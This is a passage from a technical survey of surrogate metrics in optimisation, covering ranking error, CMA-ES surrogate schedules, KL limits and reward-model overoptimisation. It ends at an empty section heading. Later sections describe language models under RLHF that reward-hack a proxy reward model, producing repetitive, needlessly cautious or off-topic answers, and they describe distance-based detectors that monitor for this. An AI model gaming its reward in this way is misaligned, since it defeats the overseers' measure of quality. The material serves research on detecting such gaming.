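If the surrogate's and the metric's rankings are unrelated and have no ties, Kendall's tau has a standard deviation of about 0.25 for 10 outputs, 0.10 for 50 and 0.07 for 100. Ten outputs make 45 pairs, but these pairs share outputs, so they are not independent. If they were, the standard deviation would be 0.15.

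By default, CMA-ES draws 10 candidates per generation in ten dimensions and 6 in two. A surrogate that orders candidates at random reaches a tau of at least 0.45 in 3.6% of populations of 10 and 14% of populations of 6. So a rule that accepts surrogates at this threshold will occasionally accept a useless one, and more often when populations are small.

The formula applies to unrelated scores. When tau is well above zero, its spread is usually smaller. The engineer can estimate this spread by resampling the outputs (not the pairs) and recalculating tau each time. Even so, with 50 outputs per check, a change from 0.5 to 0.4 could easily be noise. Random error in M also pulls tau towards zero, so an engineer who uses a listening panel should compare the surrogate's tau with the tau between two halves of the panel.

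### Setting the surrogate's lifetime

Loshchilov and colleagues used ranking error to decide how many generations a search should run on a surrogate before returning to the true metric. Their algorithm, s\*ACM-ES, begins with ten generations that use M, then repeats this cycle:

1. Fit a surrogate to the order of recently checked candidates.
2. Run CMA-ES on S alone for a set number of generations, the surrogate's lifelength.
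3. Run one generation on M and, before refitting, find the share of its pairs that S misorders.
4. Update a running average of this share, giving the new figure a weight of 0.2, and use the average to set the next lifelength.

The share in step 3 is the error before refitting again, measured in order instead of value. If E is the running average, the next lifelength is

$$\left\lfloor 20\cdot\frac{0.45-E}{0.45}\right\rfloor$$

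or zero if E is above 0.45.

The running average smooths a noisy measurement but delays the response. If E is 0.10 and the search moves to a region where S orders candidates at random, the expected error there is 0.50. The new average is then 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.18, which still allows 12 generations on the surrogate. The delay is less dangerous in s\*ACM-ES, which refits the surrogate in every cycle, than with a frozen one.

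Loshchilov and colleagues first tried fixed lifelengths on ten-dimensional test functions. On a rotated ellipsoid, alternating one surrogate generation with one true generation cut the computations of M needed to reach the target by a factor of 1.7. The largest possible factor was 2, so the surrogate generations were nearly as useful as true ones. Lifelengths between 5 and 15 gave speed-ups of 2 to 4, when perfect surrogates would have given 6 to 16. On one function, Attractive Sector, the best lifelength was zero. The adaptive algorithm was 2 to 3 times as fast as CMA-ES on functions with a single peak, in 2 to 40 dimensions. On functions with many peaks, it matched or sometimes beat CMA-ES, but by a smaller margin.

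These comparisons don't isolate the lifelength rule, since s\*ACM-ES also tunes the surrogate's settings as it runs. Repický, Bajer and colleagues (2017) provide a better test in *Adaptive Generation-Based Evolution Control for Gaussian Process Surrogate Models*. They changed only how the lifelength was set in a search that used Gaussian processes, a type of surrogate that also estimates its own uncertainty. One version used (1 − τ)/2 as the error. Another summed the rank errors of the candidates that S ranked highest. A third calculated the KL divergence between the search distributions that CMA-ES would produce from S and from M. The table gives each method's mean rank over 24 test functions at the larger of two budgets, where 1 would mean best on every function and 6 worst.

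| Method | 2 dimensions | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES without a surrogate | 4.25 | 3.58 | 3.83 | 4.42 |
| Fixed lifelength of 1 | 3.94 | 4.02 | 3.92 | 3.27 |
| Fixed lifelength of 5 | 3.12 | 4.35 | 4.42 | 4.52 |
| Adaptive, Kendall's tau | 3.46 | 2.96 | 2.40 | 2.23 |
| Adaptive, top-ranked candidates | 3.38 | 2.35 | 2.40 | 2.92 |
| Adaptive, KL divergence | 2.85 | 3.73 | 4.04 | 3.65 |

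In two dimensions the differences were not significant, perhaps partly because the populations were small and tau came from only six candidates. In 10 and 20 dimensions, the tau version was significantly better than CMA-ES and the fixed lifelength of 5. It significantly beat the fixed lifelength of 1 only in 10 dimensions at the larger budget, and Repický and colleagues call the gain over that setting minor. The comparison slightly favours the adaptive versions, because the researchers had tuned them on 12 of the 24 functions.

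Zim and Holeňa (2026), in *Artificial Neural Networks as Surrogate Models in Black Box Optimization*, use a stepped rule. Their surrogate is the average of five small neural networks, and its tau on the latest true generation determines whether the next 0, 1, 3 or 4 generations use only the surrogate. The thresholds are 0.45, 0.60 and 0.75. Putting this rule beside the one in s\*ACM-ES shows how little agreement there is about what counts as a good enough tau:

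| Tau | Misordered pairs | Generations allowed by s\*ACM-ES | Generations allowed by the 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 35% | 4 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 27.5% | 7 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 20% | 11 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 12.5% | 14 | 4 |
| 1.00 | 0% | 20 | 4 |

(The s\*ACM-ES column assumes that the running average has settled at the error shown.)

The cautious rule did not produce a good optimiser. Zim and Holeňa found no statistically significant improvement over any of four existing methods on any function in any dimension. Some of the failures were unavoidable, because their budget in ten dimensions was 2,500 computations of M, and on each of the ten functions with many peaks, the best algorithm in a 2009 archive needed over 10,000 to get close to the optimum. But their method also failed in all 30 runs on the two ten-dimensional versions of Rosenbrock's function, a curved valley, which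 another surrogate method typically solved with fewer than 2,000 computations. They compare complete methods, not their rule with a fixed lifelength, so the fault could lie in the networks or their training data rather than the thresholds.

### Adding true evaluations until the order is right

Hansen's lq-CMA-ES (2019) uses tau to decide how many candidates to evaluate with M in each generation. Its surrogate starts as a linear function and becomes quadratic as data accumulate. According to the CMA-ES software documentation, the program evaluates at least one candidate with M in every generation. If tau on recent data is below a threshold, it evaluates more, bringing the total for that generation to 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, and updates the surrogate each time. It stops when tau passes the threshold or no candidates remain.

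The program also adjusts the surrogate's scores so that no candidate scores better than the best one checked with M. An overrated candidate can still influence the search, but it can't appear to be a new best.

A search can need few checks of the surrogate against M. In a run logged on the CMA-ES project's site, the search reached its target on the ten-dimensional Rosenbrock function after 977 generations of 10 candidates, with 1,177 computations of M, or 12% of the candidates. A quadratic surrogate suits this function well because any smooth function is nearly quadratic close to its optimum. A surrogate for speech quality would probably need more checks.

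Although CMA-ES uses only the order of candidates' scores, fitting its surrogate without the score values can make the search less effective. In *Rank-based Linear-Quadratic Surrogate Assisted CMA-ES*, Gharafi, Hansen and colleagues (2025) fitted the same kind of function to the candidates' ranks instead of their scores. Their search beat CMA-ES with few exceptions but did not fully match lq-CMA-ES. A version with two surrogates, one for ranks and one for values, performed about as well as lq-CMA-ES, and sometimes better on transformed objectives. The sizes of the score differences evidently contain useful information about the shape of M.

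### A guarantee of steady improvement

The thresholds in these algorithms come from experience. Akimoto asked whether some value of tau guarantees progress. His theorem covers a family of searches that includes a simplified CMA-ES. Each draws λ candidates from a distribution, gives them weights w₁ to w_λ according to rank, and moves the distribution towards the candidates with larger weights. Let J be the average of M over the current distribution. The theorem assumes that:

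- J changes smoothly with the parameters of the distribution.
- Neither S nor M produces ties.
- The same update with M in place of S would raise J, at a guaranteed minimum rate.
- The step size is small enough, and smaller still when tau is lower.

Under these conditions, if tau over the whole current distribution stays above a threshold close enough to 1, every update raises J in expectation.

The proof compares the updates made with S and M, which differ only in their weights. A candidate's weight depends on its quantile, the share of the distribution that scores better. If S misorders few pairs, the typical candidate has nearly the same quantile under S as under M. The average squared difference in weight, multiplied by λ², is at most L²(1 − τ)/2, where L is the steepest rate at which λ times the expected weight changes with the quantile. When this difference is small enough, the loss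 it causes is less than the gain from the true update. Bian and Xie's condition for gradients similarly requires the error to be smaller than the signal.

For a general metric, the threshold may be as high as 1, which would require a perfect ranking. Akimoto calculates it for the case where M is a quadratic function with a single peak and the search uses a normal distribution:

$$\bar\tau=1-\frac{A^2}{9L^2},\qquad A=\sum_{k=1}^{\lambda}w_k\Big(1-\frac{2k}{\lambda+1}\Big)$$

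A is half the average difference between two random candidates in λ times the expected weight. The candidates' quantiles differ by 1/3 on average, so A can't exceed L/6. The threshold is therefore at least 1 − 1/324, or about 0.997, whatever weights the search uses. For a search that keeps the best five of ten with equal weights, the threshold is 0.9991, which allows S to misorder about one pair in 2,000.

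No practical method comes near this. In a population of 10, a single misordered pair reduces tau to 0.956. The theorem supports keeping tau high to keep the search on course, but it does not justify 0.45, 0.75 or any other threshold in use. Akimoto suspects that much lower values would be enough. He also points out that knowing tau over the whole distribution would require computing M everywhere, so in practice the engineer has to estimate it from a sample.

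### Surrogates trained for order

If order is what matters, a surrogate could learn it directly. In *Relational Surrogate Loss Learning*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network called ReLoss to maximise its Spearman correlation (the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks) with the metric. Ranks have no usable gradient either, so the team used a smooth approximation to sorting. They trained ReLoss on random outputs and on outputs from checkpoints of conventionally trained models, then froze it and used it to train new models.

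Training the surrogate only to match the metric's ordering left its slope almost unconstrained. For instance, S = M³ ranks every output correctly, but its gradient is 3M² times that of M. The multiplier is 0.0003 where M is 0.01 and 300 where M is 10. Huang and colleagues saw gradients vanish or explode like this, and added a penalty that keeps the length of the gradient close to 1.

The experiment compared ReLoss with cross-entropy and with a surrogate of the same design fitted to the metric's values. The task was image classification on two standard datasets, with 10 and 100 classes, and the metric was accuracy.

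| Training loss | Tau with accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.84 | 94.32% ± 0.25 | 73.61% ± 0.11 |
| Surrogate fitted to values | 0.76 | 94.11% ± 0.42 | 73.88% ± 0.32 |
| ReLoss with cross-entropy | 0.90 | 94.57% ± 0.08 | 74.15% ± 0.14 |
| ReLoss alone | 0.90 | 93.82% ± 0.32 | 73.91% ± 0.22 |

ReLoss, the surrogate trained for order, ranked outputs better than the one trained for value, and it gave the best accuracy when combined with cross-entropy. But ReLoss alone did worse than cross-entropy alone on CIFAR-10, despite its higher tau, and also on ImageNet, where accuracy was 75.9% against 76.5%. Huang and colleagues report that models trained on ReLoss alone improve very quickly at first, then slow down or get worse, a pattern that resembles the Quality-Net result. They give one correlation per task instead of tracking it through a run, so it is unclear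 whether S lost the correct order or kept it but had a poor gradient.

The gain in tau was much larger in human pose estimation, which locates the joints of a body in a photograph. The metric is the share of joints placed correctly. The usual squared-error loss had a tau of 0.33 with this metric, and ReLoss had 0.69. Although tau roughly doubled, adding ReLoss raised the share only from 85.0% to 86.1% for one model and from 86.7% to 87.3% for another.

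Huang and colleagues compared ReLoss with the edit-distance surrogate of Patel, Hodaň and Matas on text reading. Average total edit distance over seven test sets was 370 with cross-entropy, 343 with the earlier surrogate and 340 with ReLoss. The two surrogates gave nearly equal results, although the earlier method keeps refitting its surrogate during training and ReLoss stays frozen. Training the surrogate to rank outputs as the metric does may have kept it usable for more of the trajectory.

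Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, study the case where nobody can compute M during the search at all. A laboratory might have records of past molecules, for example, and want the best new one it can find without further experiments. They define the ranking error as the chance that S puts a near-optimal design no higher than a clearly worse one, and connect it to squared error with a short argument. Suppose the true scores of the two designs differ by at least g. If S misorders them, its error on at least one must be g/2 or more, and the square of that error is at least g²/4. Averaging over pairs gives

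$$\text{ranking error}\le\frac{4}{g^2}\,(R_{\text{near}}+R_{\text{worse}})$$

where the two R terms are the mean squared errors on near-optimal and worse designs. With g = 0.1 and a typical error of 0.01, the bound is 8%. With a typical error of 0.05, it is 200%, which says nothing. Low squared error thus guarantees a good ranking only when it is very low compared with the differences that matter.

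Lyu and colleagues also bound the ranking error of a surrogate trained on pairs. Their bound is the sum of the error on the training pairs, two terms for the flexibility of the surrogate and the amount of data, and a term for the mismatch between the training pairs and the pairs that matter to the search. They conclude that training for order is provably better than regression under certain conditions, such as a small g. However, this conclusion compares two upper bounds, and the method with the lower bound need not have the lower error. The bound for regression also has no mismatch term, although a surrogate fitted by regression must be applied to the same unfamiliar designs.

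To reduce the mismatch, they built a method called DAR, which trains S mostly on pairs that contrast a design from the top 20% of the data with one from the rest. For a better design a and a worse design b, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;0.4-(S(a)-S(b))\big)$$

so S is penalised until it scores a at least 0.4 above b. On five standard design tasks, DAR had an average rank of 1.6 among seven recent methods. An earlier ranking method, RaM, came second with 2.6. The scores themselves were closer than the ranks suggest. On the task of finding a DNA sequence of length 10 that binds strongly to a protein, DAR scored 0.686 and RaM 0.675, with standard deviations of about 0.05.

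Lyu and colleagues warn that a search can fail even when S ranks designs correctly, because the gradients of S may be unstable, as Huang and colleagues found. The search also still needs to stay near the data when the surrogate is trained to rank designs. In a test on a function of two variables, they fitted surrogates to the worst 60% of designs and measured the ranking error at increasing distances from those designs. DAR had the lowest error at every distance, but the error grew with distance for DAR, RaM and a surrogate fitted to values.

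## Distance from the training data as a warning

If a surrogate's errors grow with distance from its training data, as they did in Lyu and colleagues' test, that distance can serve as a warning. Measuring it requires no new values of the true metric M, so an engineer can do it at every step, even when M is a listening panel. But a large distance shows only that the outputs have changed, and the surrogate S may still be right about them.

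### A bound on ranking error

Suppose an engineer fitted S on outputs from a distribution P, and the optimiser has since moved to a distribution Q. The KL divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\Big[\ln\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}\Big]$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. With logarithms to base 2 it is the bit, which equals 0.69 nats.

Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag (2013), in *KL-based Control of the Learning Schedule for Surrogate Black-Box Optimization*, prove that this number limits how much the ranking error can change. Let ℓ(z, z′) be 1 if S misorders the pair and 0 if it doesn't. The ranking error on P is the average of ℓ over pairs drawn from P, and likewise for Q, so

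$$\begin{aligned}|\mathrm{Err}_Q-\mathrm{Err}_P|&=\Big|\iint \ell(z,z')\,\big[Q(z)Q(z')-P(z)P(z')\big]\,dz\,dz'\Big|\\&\le\iint\big|Q(z)Q(z')-P(z)P(z')\big|\,dz\,dz'\\&\le 2\int|Q(z)-P(z)|\,dz\;\le\;2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because ℓ never exceeds 1. The third follows from writing the difference of products as Q(z)[Q(z′) − P(z′)] + P(z′)[Q(z) − P(z)] and integrating each part. The last step uses Pinsker's inequality, by which ∫|Q − P| is at most √(2 KL) when KL is in nats.

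The constant is therefore 2√2, or about 2.83. The article prints 2√(2 ln 2), about 2.35, which is correct for KL in bits, but it defines KL with natural logarithms. (In the second line of its proof, the absolute value also stands outside the integral, which would make that line zero. It belongs inside.)

With either constant the bound is very loose. If S misorders 10% of pairs on its training distribution, a KL of 0.02 nats can add as much as 2√0.04, or 40 percentage points, so the bound allows an error rate of 50%, the same as random guessing. For a normal distribution that moves without changing shape, KL is half the squared shift in standard deviations, so a KL of 0.02 corresponds to a shift of only 0.2 standard deviations.

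A more careful argument reduces the constant to 1. Since ℓ lies between 0 and 1, the two errors can differ by at most half the integral in the second line. The KL between pairs of outputs is twice the KL between single outputs, so Pinsker's inequality applied to pairs gives ½√(2 · 2KL) = √KL. The bound then reaches 50% at 0.16 nats, a shift of 0.57 standard deviations, which is still less than most useful optimisation requires.

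### Retraining when the KL passes a threshold

Loshchilov and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are often loose, and they set the limit by experience instead. Their earlier algorithm, s\*ACM-ES, ran the search on S for a set number of generations. But a generation can move the search a long way or hardly at all. In the new version, KL-ACM-ES, the search runs on S until the KL between the current search distribution and the one that produced the training data passes a threshold T. The cycle is otherwise the same, except that E, the running average of the ranking error before refitting, now sets the next threshold:

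$$\ln T=6\cdot\frac{0.45-E}{0.45}$$

| Running average of misordered pairs | KL allowed before the next refit (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 403 |
| 10% | 106 |
| 20% | 28 |
| 30% | 7.4 |
| 45% | 1.0 |

At an error of 10%, the rule allows a KL over 600 times the value at which even the tighter bound can no longer rule out a random ranking. The rule works like the trust-region test, except that KL defines the trusted region and the ranking error replaces the ratio of gains.

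The search draws its candidates from a normal distribution, so the program can compute the KL exactly. If the centre moves from m to m′ and the covariance matrix changes from C to C′ in k dimensions,

$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\Big[\operatorname{tr}(C^{-1}C')+(m'-m)^{\top}C^{-1}(m'-m)-k-\ln\frac{\det C'}{\det C}\Big]$$

Very different changes in the candidates can produce the same KL divergence. In 20 dimensions, halving their spread in every direction and moving their centre by 3.6 standard deviations each give 6.4 nats. Only the move takes the search away from its data, but halving the spread makes the candidates more alike and so harder to rank.

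On the 20-dimensional Rosenbrock function, both algorithms were 2.5 to 3 times as fast as CMA-ES, and the KL rule improved on the older schedule by over 20%. The KL rule also did better on other functions that are much steeper in some directions than in others, but worse on functions with many peaks. The gain may not come from the KL rule alone, because Loshchilov and colleagues also made the population 100 times larger during the surrogate search whenever the ranking error was below 35%, and they ran s\*ACM-ES with its own default settings.

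### The gold-model experiments

KL is easy to estimate for a language model because the model assigns a probability to every answer it writes. The engineer samples answers from the current model, takes the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the starting model, and averages the results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this measure to chart how far optimisation can go before M falls.

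Human ratings would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. They used it to label the preferred answer in 100,000 pairs and trained surrogates of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 series against each surrogate and recorded the gold score. These models are small by current standards, but the method has stayed in use, and Wolf and colleagues used the same kind of stand-in to simulate repeated retraining.

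One of the two optimisers was best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one that S scores highest. Its KL follows from n alone. Let u be the share of the starting model's answers that S scores below a given answer. For the starting model, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n it has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

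This is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The formula does not depend on the accuracy of S, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives 5.9 nats whether S is perfect or scores answers at random.

Gao and colleagues write d for √KL and set the gold score of the starting model to zero. Two curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

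In both curves, α sets the early rate of improvement and β sets how quickly it fades, and their values differ between optimisers. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is where ln d = α/β − 1. Putting these values of d back into the curves gives the rest of the table.

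| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Share of the peak gain at half the peak's KL | 91% | 95% |
| Share of the peak gain at twice the peak's KL | 83% | 92% |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-n peaks at a KL of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Both curves are fairly flat around the peak, so an engineer who uses KL to decide when to stop doesn't need a precise limit. Stopping at half the peak KL loses at most a tenth of the gain.

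Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from results up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory curve for the surrogate's own score.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the fall in gold score to outputs leaving the surrogate's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the surrogate may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Under the paper's assumptions, selection error alone could not produce a fall. Larger surrogates had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher. Surrogates trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on chance. The size of the language model mattered much less. A model with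 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, having started from a better position, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL.

KL limits do not carry over from one optimiser to another. Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL than best-of-n before reaching the same gold score, and also further before the score began to fall. Adding a KL penalty to the reward did not change the gold score at any given KL. The penalty only made the run settle earlier, much as stopping early would, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

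The curve for reinforcement learning also gives a prediction about retraining. If the optimiser covers the distance d in r equal stages, with a fresh surrogate for each, and α and β stay the same, the total is

$$r\cdot R_{\text{RL}}(d/r)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln r)$$

Retraining therefore adds βd ln r. Since ln r is 0.69 for two stages, 1.10 for three and 1.39 for four, each new surrogate adds less than the one before. This roughly agrees with the small gains that Wolf and colleagues saw after their third round.

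### How far the data allow the model to go

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave a higher gold score, but they had no clean formula for how much higher. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). In their theory, the best achievable gain grows as the square root of either the KL or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

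The analysis assumes that the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let K be the KL divergence from a starting model that ignores the scores, and m the number of comparisons. Two separate limits apply to the average gain Δ.

The limit from KL comes from a general inequality, which gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The limit from the data comes from counting. The m comparisons involve at most 2m answers, and only a share p of them suit a given question. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the model can do no better than pick the best of about 2pm draws. Together,

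$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pm)\}}$$

Moving beyond a KL of about ln(pm) therefore cannot raise this ceiling. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula is more useful for adjusting a KL limit than for choosing one. Doubling the comparisons raises the data term by about 0.69 nats, and doubling n in best-of-n increases the KL by about the same amount, so twice as much data supports choosing from at most about twice as many answers. Aouad and colleagues prove that a suitable method can come within a factor of √2 of the ceiling when K and m are large.

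To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and surrogates of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each surrogate, they found the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. They then compared how well different functions of m fitted these peaks.

| Function of m (0.6-billion surrogate, no label noise) | Share of variance explained (R²) |
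|---|---|
| √(log m) | 0.992 |
| log m | 0.990 |
| √m | 0.803 |
| m | 0.571 |

Without label noise, √(log m) explained 97–99% of the variance for all three surrogate sizes. With a third of the labels randomly flipped, it explained about 95–96% for the two smaller surrogates, the only ones trained on noisy labels. For the smallest surrogate, we can't tell from the data whether √(log m) or plain log m fits better. For the two larger ones, √(log m) fits better when there is no noise. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to m or √m, so the benefit of more comparisons increases slowly between 600 and 300,000.

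This changes how to read the 2022 curves, because a KL limit that suits one surrogate is too strict for one trained on more data and too generous for one trained on less. But the theory gives only a ceiling, so it explains why gains stop but not why M falls. The fits also describe the height of the peak, whereas an engineer setting a limit needs to know the KL at which the peak occurs. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning. They did not train a language model against the surrogates or use human preferences.

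### Distance for a single output

The alternative to KL is to measure how far each output lies from the training data. KL describes a whole distribution, so it can't be used to identify which outputs are unfamiliar. It is also unavailable for many models, such as a speech-enhancement network that produces one fixed output per recording and so has no probabilities to compare.

A Gaussian process does this as part of its prediction. It is a surrogate that starts from an assumed covariance k(z, z′) between the values of M at any two outputs, usually high when they are close together. After fitting, the variance of its prediction at z is

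$$v(z)=k(z,z)-\mathbf{k}_z^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+s^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_z$$

where **K** holds the covariances among the training outputs, **k**_z those between z and each training output, and s² is the variance of the noise in M. Take a single noiseless training output at distance r, and let the covariance be exp(−r²/2L²), where L is the distance over which M typically changes. The variance is then 1 − exp(−r²/L²). It is zero at the training output, 22% of its maximum at r = L/2, 63% at r = L and 98% at r = 2L. Beyond that it can hardly grow, so it can't distinguish an output that is far away from one that is extremely far away.

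The formula for the variance v does not include the values of M. They affect v only if the engineer uses them to choose L and s. If L is too large, v stays low in places where M has already changed direction, and the warning comes too late.

Other scores separate distance from prediction. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, describe several common ones. A kernel density estimate places a small bump of width h on each of the n training outputs and adds them up. In D dimensions the estimated density is

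$$\hat p(z)=\frac{1}{nh^D}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\Big(\frac{z-z_i}{h}\Big)$$

where K is the shape of the bump, and the warning score is −ln p̂(z). This works badly in many dimensions, where almost every output is far from all the others, so the engineer has to choose or compress the features first. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress outputs and rebuild them. The warning score is the squared error of the rebuilt version, on the assumption that the network rebuilds familiar outputs better. A flexible autoencoder may rebuild unfamiliar ones just as well.

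The Mahalanobis distance is simpler. It measures how far an output's features h lie from the training mean μ, relative to how much the training data vary in that direction:

$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The earlier example with M = z₁ − z₂ and S = z₁ + 5z₂ shows why the direction matters. If the training outputs have a standard deviation of 1 in z₁ and only 0.01 in z₂, the optimiser's step of 0.1 in z₁ and 0.5 in z₂ takes an average output to a Mahalanobis distance of 50. A step of the same length along z₁ takes it only to 0.51. The two steps are equal in ordinary distance, but S wrongly predicts the change in M only for the step that involves z₂.

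For a linear surrogate there is a direct connection between this distance and error. Suppose S = θᵀh and M = θ\*ᵀh, with features that average zero, and suppose the fit guarantees that (θ − θ\*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ\*) is at most B. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|S-M|\le\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h}=\sqrt{B}\,D(h)$$

The largest possible error grows in proportion to the distance from the training data. The variance of a Gaussian process with a linear covariance function grows with essentially the same quantity. The argument holds only if M is a linear function of the features. If the features leave out something that affects M, such as a faint hiss, two recordings at the same distance can have very different errors.

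### Outliers inside a reward model

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) give the bound for linear surrogates in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, where they use the Mahalanobis distance to detect overoptimisation in language models. They measure it inside their own reward model, InfoRM, which compresses each answer into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. InfoRM is trained to make this vector predict which answer people preferred, with a penalty for carrying other information about the text.

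The detector works in four steps:

1. Collect answers from the starting model and compute the mean and covariance of their vectors.
2. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of each answer from the model under training.
3. Flag an answer if a distance that large would have a probability below 1% for the starting model.
4. Track the share of flagged answers during the run.

The third step assumes that the vectors are normally distributed, in which case the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each number in the vector. With 128 numbers, an ordinary answer lies about 11.3 from the mean, and the threshold is about 13.0. A limit of 2 or 3 standard deviations, which works in one dimension, would therefore flag almost every answer.

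Miao and colleagues tested the idea on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 sets of questions. GPT-4 labelled an answer as hacked if it was very repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. In every combination of model and question set, hacked answers lay much further from the mean than normal ones. In runs against a standard reward model, the share of flagged answers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The win rate against the starting model, also judged by GPT-4, fell late in these runs.

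They also used the share of flagged answers to decide when to stop a run. With Llama2-7B on two sets of questions, a model trained with a standard reward model and stopped this way beat both one trained to the end and one trained with a KL penalty. InfoRM only monitored the run in this test, so a team could keep its existing reward model and add InfoRM as a separate detector.

The same distance can also limit drift during optimisation if the program subtracts a multiple of it from the reward. Miao and colleagues compared this with a KL penalty, using InfoRM as the reward model in both cases. On questions about helpfulness, Llama2-7B trained with the distance penalty won 57% of comparisons against the KL version and lost 13%. On questions about harmlessness, it won 30% and lost 24%, and the rest were ties. They suggest that a KL penalty restricts every change in wording, while the distance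 penalty restricts only changes that affect the vector.

The choice of vector matters, because outliers inside a standard reward model did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. Even inside InfoRM, ordinary distance and cosine distance failed to separate hacked answers from normal ones in the one case Miao and colleagues tested. They also removed the most extreme starting answers so that the rest would look more normal. This shrinks the estimated covariance, so more than 1% of ordinary answers may exceed the threshold. A team should measure the false-alarm rate on fresh answers from the starting model before relying on the 1% figure. The labels cover only three kinds of bad answer, so a fluent, relevant answer with a false claim would count as normal.

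### A comparison of detectors

Mittag and colleagues' benchmark, published in July 2026, compares eight detectors under the same conditions. A trained program lands a simulated spacecraft, and one of nine faults begins a third of the way through. A sensor becomes noisy, an engine sticks, or the spacecraft starts to respond differently to its engines. The researchers fitted each detector on 30 normal landings and tested it on 20 landings with each fault. The benchmark doesn't involve surrogates or reward models.

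The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a faulty moment a higher score than a normal one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The false-alarm column gives the share of normal moments that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of faulty ones. The delay is the number of steps, out of a possible 334, that the detector took to raise an alarm at its own preset threshold.

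| Detector | Mean AUROC | False alarms | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of a moving window | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Disagreement among several models | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Divergence of nearby trajectories | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
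| Accumulated deviation from the mean | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

The Mahalanobis distance, which worked so well in InfoRM, came sixth. It scored 0.981 when the fault shifted all the sensor readings at once, but did worse on faults that changed how the readings related to one another over time, which a distance computed from the readings at a single moment can't capture. The distance formula probably matters less than whether its inputs reflect the failure.

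No detector was best on every fault. When the sensors reported readings from several steps earlier, each reading was normal but late, so the density detectors had nothing abnormal to detect, and no detector of any kind scored above 0.697. Statistics from a moving window did far better on noisy, missing or shuffled readings, scoring at least 0.998. This agrees with the rubric experiments by Wang and colleagues, where monitors that judged each step separately missed half of the runs.

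A detector can rank moments well and still raise the alarm late. When the researchers altered the spacecraft's response to its engines, the prediction-error detector had an AUROC of 0.927 but took 297 steps on average to raise an alarm, because its threshold was preset to the highest score seen on a held-out set of normal landings. The window statistics had a lower AUROC of 0.899 but took 27 steps on average.

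Many detectors' scores also rose during normal landings. The divergence detector separated late moments from early ones with an AUROC of 0.812 even when nothing had gone wrong. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each faulty moment with the same moment of a normal landing. A language model also moves steadily away from its starting point in a healthy training run, so a rising distance alone is not evidence of drift. Comparing it with the distance at the same step of an earlier run that was sound according to M is more informative.

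The benchmark covers one simulated task and one trained program, so the exact order of the detectors may not hold elsewhere.

### From unfamiliar to wrong

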